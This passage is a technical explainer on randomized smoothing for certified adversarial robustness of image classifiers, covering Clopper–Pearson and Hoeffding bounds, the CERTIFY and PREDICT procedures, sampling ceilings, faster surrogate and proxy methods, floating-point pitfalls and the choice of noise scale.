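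The 2026 papers apply it to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker alters some training examples as well as the image to be classified. The defence then needs randomness in training too. Rose and Oprea note that the half-space method works only for simple kinds of noise, and that each new combination would need its own derivation by hand. A computer can instead combine the privacy profiles for the separate sources of randomness.

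Saxena and colleagues have one case that we can work out directly. Split the training data into N parts, train a separate classifier on each, and let every noisy copy of the image go to a classifier chosen at random. Somebody who changes m training examples affects at most m of the N classifiers. The profile of the combination is then

δ(ε) = m/N + (1 − m/N) · δ_noise(ε)

where δ_noise is the profile of the Gaussian noise alone. Suppose that such a system has 100 classifiers and the running example's scores and noise. If nobody has touched the training data, the certified size is 0.53 as before. If an attacker may have changed up to five training examples, the same condition gives 0.48.

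Tight certificates of this kind need hockey-stick divergences, which aren't always available. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) notes that they are harder to estimate in general, whereas Rényi divergences are easy to compute for many kinds of noise. Rose and Oprea recommend hockey-stick divergences wherever possible and Rényi divergences of every order otherwise. So the Rényi approach is still used for complicated defences, even though the half-space formula replaced it for Gaussian noise on a single image.

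## What happens when the scores are estimated from a limited number of samples?

So far we have treated p_A and p_B as known, but we can't compute them exactly for a neural network. Each is an average over every possible noise draw, an integral that has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values and no formula. We instead estimate the scores from n noisy copies of the image, a method called Monte Carlo sampling.

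A sample average can be above or below the true score, and an overestimate of p_A would make the certified size too large. We therefore compute the size from a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, chosen so that both hold with probability at least 1 − α. Every size formula in the earlier sections increases with p_A and decreases with p_B, so when both bounds hold, the computed size is no larger than the one the true scores would give.

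### PixelDP's interval

Lecuyer and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for averages of any independent numbers between 0 and 1. With n draws and k labels, every label's true average score lies within

√( ln(2k/α) / 2n )

of its sample average, with probability at least 1 − α. The interval has to cover all k labels because we don't know in advance which one is the true runner-up. Each label can be off in two directions, so there are 2k ways to fail, and each gets a share α/2k of the failure probability.

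With 300 draws, ten labels and 95% confidence, the margin of error is √(ln 400 / 600) ≈ 0.10. If the sample averages in the running example are exactly 0.8 and 0.1, we have to use 0.7 and 0.2 instead, which lowers PixelDP's L_max from 0.18 to 0.10. The same margin of error lowers L_max from 0.28 to 0.19 for the confident input, and from 0.07 to 0.02 for the third image, which has scores of 0.5 and 0.2.

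The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it from 0.10 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many samples, about 30,000 in total.

### Clopper–Pearson bounds for votes

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the score is 0.5 or 0.99. We can get a tighter margin if each noisy copy counts as one vote for a single label, because the number of votes for a label then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. For example, a label is very unlikely to get 297 of 300 votes unless its true score is close to 1.

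If k of the n copies vote for label A, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α. With 240 votes out of 300 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.758. If p_A were below 0.758, 240 or more votes would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Votes for A, out of 300 | Hoeffding, one-sided | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.729 | 0.758 |
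| 297 | 0.919 | 0.974 |

The second row matters more for certified sizes because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. In that row, the size σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) rises from 1.40σ to 1.95σ.

The textbook interval, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, would be unsafe here. If all n copies vote for A, the estimated standard error is zero, so the lower bound would be 1 and the certified size infinite. Clopper–Pearson bounds hold for any n and any count, but they apply only to vote counts, so a classifier that averages raw scores has to use Hoeffding's inequality or a similar bound.

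### CERTIFY, line by line

Cohen and colleagues compute the size with a procedure called CERTIFY:

```
function CERTIFY(base classifier, σ, x, n₀, n, α):
1   votes₀ = votes from n₀ noisy copies of x
2   A      = label with the most votes in votes₀
3   votes  = votes from n new noisy copies of x
4   low    = Clopper–Pearson lower bound for votes[A] out of n
5   if low > ½: return A and the size σ · Φ⁻¹(low)
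6   else:       return ABSTAIN
```

Lines 1 and 2 guess the leading label. A small n₀ is enough, since one label usually dominates, and the default is 100.

Line 3 draws new copies because the first set would give a biased count. We picked A because its count in that set was high, so that count would partly reflect chance. The default for n is 100,000.

Line 4 finds a one-sided lower bound on p_A, with a default α of 0.001. Many software libraries offer only two-sided intervals, which split the failure probability between the two ends, so Cohen and colleagues pass 2α to theirs and keep the lower end.

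Line 5 uses the shorter formula from the previous section, with 1 − low in place of the runner-up's score. If low is one half or less, that formula gives no positive size, so the procedure abstains.

A wrong guess in line 2 usually results in no certificate rather than a false one. If the guessed label doesn't have the highest true score, its true score is at most one half, so it passes the check in line 5 with probability at most α.

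Suppose that the fraction of votes for A in the running example is exactly 0.8. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, CERTIFY gives these sizes:

| Noisy copies n | Lower bound on p_A | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.653 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.759 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.787 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.796 | 0.41 |

The tight formula gave 0.53 when both scores were known exactly. At 100,000 copies, sampling error accounts for only about 0.01 of the difference, and the shortcut accounts for the rest. If we instead bound all ten labels separately, giving half of α to the leader and splitting the other half among the nine rivals, we can certify 0.52 from the same 100,000 votes.

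Cohen and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that the votes not going to the leader usually go almost entirely to one rival. When that is true, 1 − p_A is close to p_B, so the shortcut reduces the certified attack size only slightly. The shortcut fails badly for the third image, whose scores are 0.5 and 0.2. The tight formula certifies 0.21, but CERTIFY will almost always abstain, however many copies it uses.

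### PREDICT, for when only the label matters

A user who needs a label and no size can use a cheaper procedure:

```
function PREDICT(base classifier, σ, x, n, α):
1   votes = votes from n noisy copies of x
2   A, B  = the two labels with the most votes
3   p     = two-sided p-value for votes[A] heads
            in votes[A] + votes[B] tosses of a fair coin
4   if p ≤ α: return A
5   else:     return ABSTAIN
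```

Lines 3 and 4 test whether A's lead over B could easily be due to chance. With counts of 60 and 30, the p-value is about 0.002, so PREDICT abstains at α = 0.001. With 65 and 25, it is below 0.0001, so PREDICT returns A. Choosing A and B after seeing the counts would normally invalidate such a test, but Hung and Fithian proved in 2019 that this one remains valid. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's is at most α.

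Cohen and colleagues tried it on ImageNet with σ = 0.25:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 1% |

Reducing the number of noisy copies of each image from 10,000 to 100 lowers accuracy by only four points, because most of the extra abstentions are on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway.

A certificate from CERTIFY applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which nobody can run exactly, so a deployed system runs PREDICT on the attacked image instead. If the attack is within the certified size, PREDICT returns the certified label or abstains, except with a probability of at most 2α, one α for each procedure.

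### One interval serves every threshold

The confidence statement covers the bounds on the scores, and the certified size is computed from those bounds by arithmetic. If the bounds hold, the size is valid, and so is every yes-or-no answer we derive from it. We can therefore check T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 against the running example's size of 0.41 without increasing the probability of failure. PixelDP's search over ε doesn't increase it either, nor does computing the size with two formulas and keeping the larger.

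Someone who runs CERTIFY ten times with new noise each time and keeps the largest size has a failure probability of up to 10α. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by submitting the same altered image repeatedly until the noise happens to produce a false certificate. Limiting repeat submissions, or reusing the stored result for an identical image, would prevent the simplest version of this attack. The only other way they name to raise the chance of a false certificate is to gain control of the source of randomness.

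Checking a Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch and stopping as soon as it is high enough is also unsafe. The bound is valid only when the number of copies is fixed in advance, and each extra check adds another chance that it will be high enough by luck.

### The sampling ceiling

Take the best possible case, in which all n copies vote for A. If the true score is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the p at which that probability equals α, so

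low = α^(1/n)

and the largest size that CERTIFY can ever return is

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

At α = 0.001, the ceiling is:

| Noisy copies n | α^(1/n) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Each further tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the certified radius. By this formula, a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies (Cohen and colleagues' rough figure is 100,000), and 5σ takes about 24 million.

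The ceiling explains why certified-accuracy curves drop abruptly to zero. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the ceiling is 1.91. Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 29% at an attack size of 1.5 and zero at 2.0. Many of the images certified at 1.5 may well be robust at 2.0, but 100,000 votes aren't enough to certify that at this noise scale.

The certified attack size in the running example is far below the ceiling, and using more than 10,000 copies barely increases it. Extra copies mainly increase the certified size for images whose scores are already close to 1.

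### What α means across a test set

With α = 0.001, each run of CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a size larger than the true scores justify. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is at most ten such sizes on average. There may still be no successful attack below an unjustified size, since the smallest successful attack may be larger still.

Because of these possible errors, Cohen and colleagues call the share of images that CERTIFY gets right and certifies "approximate" certified accuracy. They also give a correction. If Y of m test images pass, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise, the true certified accuracy is at least

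(1/(1 − α)) · ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) )

The ImageNet result of 49% at an attack size of 0.5 was measured on 500 images. With ρ = 0.01, the corrected figure is 48.2%. For 10,000 images, the correction is about 0.2 percentage points. Using 500 images to represent all of ImageNet adds a larger uncertainty, about ±4 points at 95% confidence by the usual formula. The correction doesn't cover this uncertainty because it treats the test set as fixed.

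Users who want every certificate in a batch to hold at once can divide α by the number of images, which reduces the certified sizes only slightly. For 10,000 images and a total failure probability of 0.001, each image gets α = 10⁻⁷. With 100,000 copies of each image, the ceiling drops from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and the running example's size drops from 0.414 to 0.409.

### Computing cost, and how to use fewer copies

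Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on one 2018 graphics card. PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. PixelDP takes less time to certify a prediction because it uses fewer copies. Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 300 were typically enough, which took 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single run, and that 25 were enough to identify the top label. The copies are independent, so a large machine can process many at once, but the total computation stays the same.

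A small pilot sample can give us a rough estimate of p_A, which we can use to choose n for that image. For the running example, most users would settle for n = 10,000. The guarantee still holds for each input, provided that we leave the pilot samples out of the final bound.

The saving depends on the rule and on how much certified size one is willing to lose. In *RRISE*, a version modelled on work by Seferis and colleagues used an average of 5,883 copies per CIFAR-10 image instead of 10,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) timed an older method of this type, by Chen and colleagues, at 6.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 9.8 for standard sampling. That method saved only about a tenth of the time on ImageNet, and its certified accuracy was a few points lower on both datasets.

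If we only need to know whether the certified attack size reaches a preset value T, we can stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. This requires a sequential test that remains valid however often we check the results. Voráček's 2024 work on the statistics of smoothing uses such tests, which can be built as betting games.

For the running example's size to reach T = 0.25 with σ = 0.5, p_A has to be at least Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.691. To test this, we start with a stake of 1 and guess that p_A is 0.8. Each vote for A multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.691 ≈ 1.16, and each vote for another label multiplies it by 0.2/0.309 ≈ 0.65. If p_A were 0.691 or lower, the stake would not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α would be at most α. So once the stake reaches 1,000, we can stop and certify the image at α = 0.001.

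With p_A = 0.8, this takes about 230 copies on average. With a matching guess, an image with p_A = 0.99 needs about 22 copies, while one with p_A = 0.70 needs about 40,000. Nearly all the computation goes into images close to the threshold. A bad guess makes the test slower, but the test remains valid as long as the guess is above 0.691.

The guarantee again holds for each input, though the test only confirms that the certified size reaches a single threshold, T. Lin and colleagues timed Voráček's method at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for standard sampling, and at 24.9 seconds compared with 123.5 on ImageNet, with practically the same certified accuracy. The version in *RRISE*, which uses early stopping to estimate a size, saved much less, needing 7,281 copies out of 10,000. For a fixed threshold, sequential testing looks like the best option here, since it saves time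 without weakening the guarantee.

### RRISE: predicting the score

Three methods from 2026 go further and eliminate most or all of the noisy copies at prediction time. They differ in what they can still guarantee.

*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean image the scores that sampling would have produced. The training targets are vote shares from noisy copies of the training images. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and further training changes only its last part.

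A trained network's predictions come with no guarantee, so the method adds a calibration step:

1. Take a set of held-out images. For each, compute the surrogate's top score, and use noisy copies to find a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true score of the same label.
2. Subtract the lower bound from the surrogate's score. This shows how far the surrogate may have overestimated.
3. Choose a correction c that is at least as large as this difference for most of the images, for example 75% of them.
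4. For a new image with a surrogate score of q, report the size σ · Φ⁻¹(q − c), or abstain if q − c is one half or less.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, q − c is a valid lower bound on p_A with a probability set in advance. That probability is an average over images, so the bound may fail often for one kind of image and almost never for another. Running the method again on the same image won't help, because it draws no new noise.

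On four image datasets, *RRISE* correctly labelled and certified at some positive size a share of images within 0.84 percentage points of the share for sampling with 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, the shares were 70.3% for *RRISE* and 70.9% for sampling. Including the computation needed to prepare the surrogate, *RRISE* used less computation in total than sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 images, and less than the two adaptive methods after about 200,000.

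These main results use a confidence level of only 75% for both the surrogate and sampling. At that level, 100 copies can be enough for sampling to show that a size is positive, because 54 votes for a label establish a score above one half. So a large part of the 10,000-fold saving comes from choosing 10,000 copies as the baseline.

A more serious problem arises during an actual attack. The certificate for a clean image x guarantees that the smoothed classifier keeps its label at every nearby x + v. But the deployed system runs the surrogate, an ordinary network that may well change its label at x + v. The calibration can't rule this out, because an attacked image doesn't come from the calibration distribution. The sizes are still useful for judging how robust a smoothed classifier is on ordinary data, but protection against an attack would require running the smoothed classifier itself on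 the image received.

### Proxy certificates: an average guarantee that covers attacks

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) includes attacked inputs in the guarantee. Its method gives a yes or no answer for a preset attack size T. It runs the model on one noisy copy of the image and approves the prediction if the label's score on that copy is above a cut-off λ.

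To set λ, they run the full sampling certificate on a few hundred clean images, which don't need labels. Only an image that fails the full certificate can lead to a false approval, meaning that the proxy approves a prediction which an attack has changed. They therefore choose the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of the failing images. With n calibration images, a tolerated false-approval rate of 5% and Gaussian noise, "few enough" means

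(1 + number approved) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − T/σ)

The right-hand side is lower than 5% because an attack can raise the proxy's approval rate over the noise. That rate is a smoothed score, so the half-space argument bounds how far an attack of size T can raise it.

This inequality also implies that the method stops working when T is too large. With σ = 0.5 and 500 calibration images, the proxy is allowed to approve up to twelve of the failing images at T = 0.14, but only one at T = 0.5. At T = 0.75, the right-hand side is about 0.0008 while the left-hand side is at least 1/501 ≈ 0.002, so no cut-off passes, however good the proxy is. Zargarbashi and colleagues give no results for the basic version at 0.75. A variant that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image certifies 39% of ImageNet images at that size with a vision transformer, compared with 60% for the full certificate.

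For an ImageNet classifier at T = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, they report:

| | Images certified | Certified accuracy | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 48.5% | 51 |
| Proxy, then sampling if it rejects | 72.4% | not given here | 829 |

The proxy needs one run, and the other 50 determine the label by majority vote. The paper's headline speedup of 1,950-fold excludes those 50 runs. Including them reduces it to 39-fold. The combined version certifies slightly more images than sampling does, because the proxy accepts some images that would fail the full certification.

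The 5% limit applies to all inputs, including those that the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, as many as 9% of those approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3% of all inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed 5% for particular classes. They suggest uses such as monitoring and auditing large datasets, where a few errors are tolerable. The method suits those uses better than a setting where a single mistake is serious and an attacker can look for the images on which the proxy is weakest.

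### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing: fast, but what is certified?

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with an approximation. They run the network once on the clean image and compute how its internal features would change for a very small change in the input. They assume this linear relationship also holds for the full noise and treat the network's raw outputs under noise as Gaussian. They then convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from it is fast because it doesn't require running the network. They count how often label A has the highest probability, compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from that count, and apply the usual size formula.

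This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 seconds for sampling. For one of the networks, it took 1.4 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a very small computer, instead of 691 seconds.

Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but I can't see how the proof supports that, and the numbers are evidence against it. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real network under noise. One theorem in the paper bounds the error of converting the Gaussian into the Dirichlet when the outputs vary little enough, but the size formula doesn't account for that error, and the theorem doesn't address the straight-line assumption. So the method proves nothing about the real smoothed classifier, either for each input or on average.

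The experiments suggest the gap is large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, sampling with 100,000 copies certified 8.4% of images correctly at size zero, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified 85.4%. Sampling at that scale measures p_A to within about half a percentage point. So for roughly 77% of the images, the method gives the correct label a score above one half when its sampled score is not above one half, or only barely. This is much better explained by the approximation missing what the noise does to the network than by higher certified accuracy, which is how the paper presents it. The method may still be useful as a quick estimate, like CLEVER, if somebody checks it against sampling first.

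### Rounding errors

Even a correctly sampled certificate assumes that the computer adds truly Gaussian noise to x. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so small numbers are spaced more closely than large ones. In 2023 Voráček and Hein showed that this floating-point representation can make randomized smoothing certificates false.

A single pixel illustrates why. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers between ½ and 1 are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, and numbers between ¼ and ½ are multiples of 2⁻²⁵. Suppose the pixel's noisy value is about 0.3.

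- If the original pixel was 0, the noisy value is the noise itself, so it can be any multiple of 2⁻²⁵.
- If the original pixel was 1, the noise was about −0.7, which is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴. The sum is then a multiple of 2⁻²⁴ too.

A noisy pixel value that is an odd multiple of 2⁻²⁵ shows that the original pixel was not 1. In exact arithmetic, the two noise distributions overlap, so no single value could rule out either original value. A base classifier that reads the last digit can tell the distributions apart much better than the half-space argument allows, and the evidence accumulates over many pixels. Its smoothed version could then change its label under an attack much smaller than the certified size.

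This probably affects few certificates in practice, because there is no obvious reason why a network trained in the ordinary way would depend on the last digit. But the proof is supposed to hold for every base classifier, including one that somebody has tampered with.

We can fix this by adding the noise on one fixed grid, such as multiples of 1/256 of a brightness step, that contains all the possible pixel values. We store pixels and noise as whole numbers of grid steps, rounding the Gaussian noise to the nearest step before adding it. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the result is the same as if we had added exact Gaussian noise to the pixel and then rounded the sum. That rounding is a fixed operation on the noisy image, so we can count it as the first step of the base classifier, and the theorem applies again with the same size. We still have to draw the rounded noise with the right probabilities.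 If the generator is slightly off, we can bound the effect and add the bound to α.

Rounding inside the network needs no such correction, because the theorem holds for whatever function the computer evaluates, including its rounding. This is an advantage over verifiers that analyse a network layer by layer, which have to account for rounding in every layer.

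## How does the noise scale affect the size, and may it differ between inputs?

For a fixed p_A, the certified size R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) grows in proportion to the noise scale σ. But more noise also obscures the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and p_A usually falls. Doubling σ therefore increases the certified size only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by less than half. In the running example, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the size as long as p_A stays above 0.66. If p_A starts at 0.99, it has to stay above 0.88.

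### One image gains and another loses

With a flat boundary between two labels, the two effects cancel exactly, so the size is the same for every σ. Other shapes favour more noise or less. Take two images and suppose that the base classifier's label changes in only one direction:

```
Cat image       dog    |-------- cat --------|    dog
                     -0.5         x         0.5

Truck image     truck      x     |-- car --|    truck
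                           0    0.3       0.8
```

The cat image is in the middle of a band of width 1, with "dog" on both sides. The truck image is surrounded by "truck", except for a strip of "car" between 0.3 and 0.8 away on one side.

| σ | Cat image: p_A | Size | Truck image: p_A | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.42 | 0.886 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.24 | 0.781 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.383 | label lost | 0.830 | 0.95 |

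As the noise increases, the certified attack size shrinks for the cat image until its label changes, but keeps growing for the truck image. But once σ exceeds about 0.37, more than half of the noisy copies of any image land outside the strip, so the smoothed classifier never predicts "car" and misclassifies every car in the strip.

As σ grows, labels that occupy bounded regions lose space to the labels around them, so accuracy falls more for some classes than for others. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) describes this as a known problem of fairness between classes.

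Easy images have a further reason to prefer more noise, because the sampling ceiling on their size is proportional to σ.

### The trade-off in the first experiments

Lecuyer and colleagues measured how much ordinary accuracy PixelDP loses as the noise grows. With their usual settings, σ is about 2.5 times the construction attack bound. MNIST, in the last column, is a dataset of handwritten digits.

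| Construction attack bound | σ | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 77.5% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | not reported | 93.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 11% |

The paper's text mistakenly repeats the ImageNet figure, 37.7%, for CIFAR-10 in the last row. Accuracy on the digits barely falls up to σ = 0.76 and then drops to the level of guessing.

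The noisier networks did better at large attack sizes. On CIFAR-10, the network built for attacks of 0.3 had higher certified accuracy than the one built for 0.1 at every threshold above about 0.14. This is partly because PixelDP's proof cannot certify attack sizes above 0.57σ. That limit puts the less noisy network's certified accuracy at zero from 0.145 onwards, so the noisier network had to overtake it by then. With a tighter proof, the less noisy network might have stayed ahead up to a larger threshold.

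Cohen and colleagues, whose proof has no such cap, found the same pattern on ImageNet in 2019. Of the three noise scales they tried, 0.25 was best for attacks of size 0.5, 0.5 was best for sizes 1.0 and 1.5, and 1.0 was best for sizes from 2.0 to 3.0. Accuracy without an attack was 67% at a noise scale of 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

### Where the gains since 2019 came from

The proof for Gaussian noise has not changed since 2019, because no larger size can be proved from the two scores. Researchers have instead looked for base classifiers that keep p_A high under heavy noise.

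The first gains came from training. Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images, and SmoothAdv added attacked images, which raised ImageNet certified accuracy at size 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

Removing the noise before classifying brought a larger improvement. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary image classifier. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing Gaussian noise, the same kind that smoothing adds. The denoiser counts as part of the base classifier, so the proof applies unchanged.

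The two kinds of noise do need matching. A diffusion model expects a noisy image of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where z is standard normal noise and a depends on the step of the diffusion process. Smoothing produces x + σz. Multiplying that by √a gives the right form if

σ² = (1 − a) / a

These models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as ours. Noise with σ = 0.5 on our scale has σ = 1.0 on theirs, so a = ½, and we halve any certified size computed on their scale to convert it to ours.

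Carlini and colleagues ran the denoiser only once per noisy copy, although generating a picture takes hundreds of steps. Running it once was faster and also made the classifier more accurate. They argue that repeated steps destroy information about the original image, so the denoiser has to fill in details, which partly determines what the image shows.

They certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at size 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method they list and 16% for PixelDP. These results are not directly comparable, because their classifier had 305 million parameters and was trained on extra data. At size 3.0 they certified only 13.1%, while the best method that trained its own network on noisy images had certified 23.4%.

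Two papers from 2025 improved the results at large attack sizes. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address the denoiser's errors. The denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images of a kind it has not seen before. Their method searches for the noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify, and trains the classifier on the resulting images.

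Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) dropped the separate denoiser in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They first trained one network to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, from almost clean to almost pure noise, and then trained it on the labels. Certifying an image with 10,000 copies took 6 seconds with their base model, compared with almost 4 minutes for the diffusion method on the same hardware. A deeper version raised certified accuracy at an attack size of 1.0 from 45.6% to 51.2%.

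The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet:

| Attack size | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 51.2% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% | 40.0% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 32.6% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 15% | not reported | 25.0% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | not reported | 29% |

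The last column has the highest figures throughout, but they come from only 100 images, so each could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points. The lead over the 2022 result at size 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested the diffusion method with a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, and got 59% at size 1.0 and 22% at size 3.0. This suggests that plain fine-tuning accounts for much of the gain, and their search for confusing noise for the rest.

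On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the attack size. At 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% certified accuracy after fine-tuning, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 62.8% with a smaller classifier, and Cohen and colleagues reached 43%. At 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues had the highest accuracy at 46.6%, compared with 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues and 22% for Cohen and colleagues.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, add randomness inside a network whose slope is limited by design. Their ImageNet figures are 55.6% at size 0.5 and 24.8% at size 2.0, lower than the best of 2025. Their comparison with other methods is hard to trust. For plain smoothing with σ = 0.25, they list 48.7% at size 0.25 and zero at 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at 0.5. They also list an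 adaptive method with σ = 0.25 as certifying 26.7% of images at size 1.5. By the usual formula, certifying a size six times σ would take about seven billion noisy copies per image.

### Choosing the best σ for each image breaks the proof

Since the cat image does best with little noise and the truck image with a lot, it is tempting to give each image its own σ. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose the σ that gives the largest certified size:

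σ*(x) = the σ that maximises (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Both scores depend on σ here. The search works as follows:

1. Start from a default σ₀ and note the label it gives. The search keeps this label.
2. Draw standard normal noise z, and average the scores over copies of the form x + σz.
3. Compute the size, and how fast it would change if σ changed slightly.
4. Move σ a little in the direction that increases the size, and repeat from step 2.

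Writing the noise as σz keeps the random draws separate from σ, which makes the estimate in step 3 much steadier.

The theorem covers a classifier that uses the same σ at x and at x + v. If the classifier chooses σ separately for each image, the attacker's image x + v may get a different σ, and the certificate computed at x doesn't apply to it.

The method fails on the truck image when the default is σ₀ = 0.25 and the options are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The certified size for this image is largest at σ = 1.0, so the method reports 0.95. Once the image has moved about 0.32 towards the strip of cars, the default noise gives the label "car". The search keeps that label and selects σ = 0.25, the only option at which "car" wins. An attack of about 0.32 therefore changes the label, although the reported size was 0.95.

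Súkeník and colleagues found this error in several published methods and concluded that those methods' results were not trustworthy. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns of the same problem in methods that adapt the noise to both the input and the perturbation.

### Remembering earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repair it with a memory. The system stores every image it has classified, with its label and its certified region, which is the ball of all images closer than the certified size. It never lets two regions with different labels overlap. When a new image conflicts with a stored one, there are two cases:

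- If the new image lies inside the stored region, it gets the stored label, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If it lies outside but the regions overlap, it keeps its label, and its region shrinks until they no longer do.

This makes the certificates valid, but the answers depend on the order in which images arrive. Suppose the truck image comes first and the system stores a region of size 0.95. A real photo of a car from the middle of the strip, 0.55 away, then gets the label "truck". If the car comes first, it gets the right label and a size of 0.12, and the truck's size shrinks to 0.43. The memory also keeps growing, and separate machines can't process images independently.

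Alfarra and colleagues encountered no such conflict in their experiments, so the repair did not reduce any of their sizes. This is weak evidence that conflicts are rare under attack, because ordinary test images usually lie much further apart than an image and its attacked version. They report that, without retraining, certified accuracy at an attack size of 0.5 was 5.4% higher than with the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% higher on ImageNet. When they also adapted σ during training, the gains were 9% and 6%.

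### How fast may σ vary?

If σ changes only slowly from one image to the next, a proof might account for the change without requiring memory. Súkeník and colleagues calculated how slowly σ must change, and the limit is discouragingly strict for images.

The trouble comes from the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7, and that length varies by only about 0.35 from draw to draw. With σ = 0.475, the length is about 26.3. A base classifier that measured how far a noisy copy lies from x could almost always identify which σ produced it. The two noise distributions barely overlap even when they have the same centre, so we can infer almost nothing about the score under one σ from a high score under the other.

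The worst case is accordingly no longer a half-space. It is a ball, or everything outside a ball, because the ratio of the two densities now depends on the distance from a certain point. From this, Súkeník and colleagues derived how far σ can drop between an image and its attacked version before certification becomes impossible. The table gives the smallest permitted ratio of the lower σ to the higher:

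| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

In practice, σ can vary even less than these ratios allow, because they leave no room for the attack itself. A CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999 and σ = 0.5 has a certified size of 1.55 under constant noise. Certifying even a size of 1.0 with varying noise would require σ to be above 0.476 for every image within that distance.

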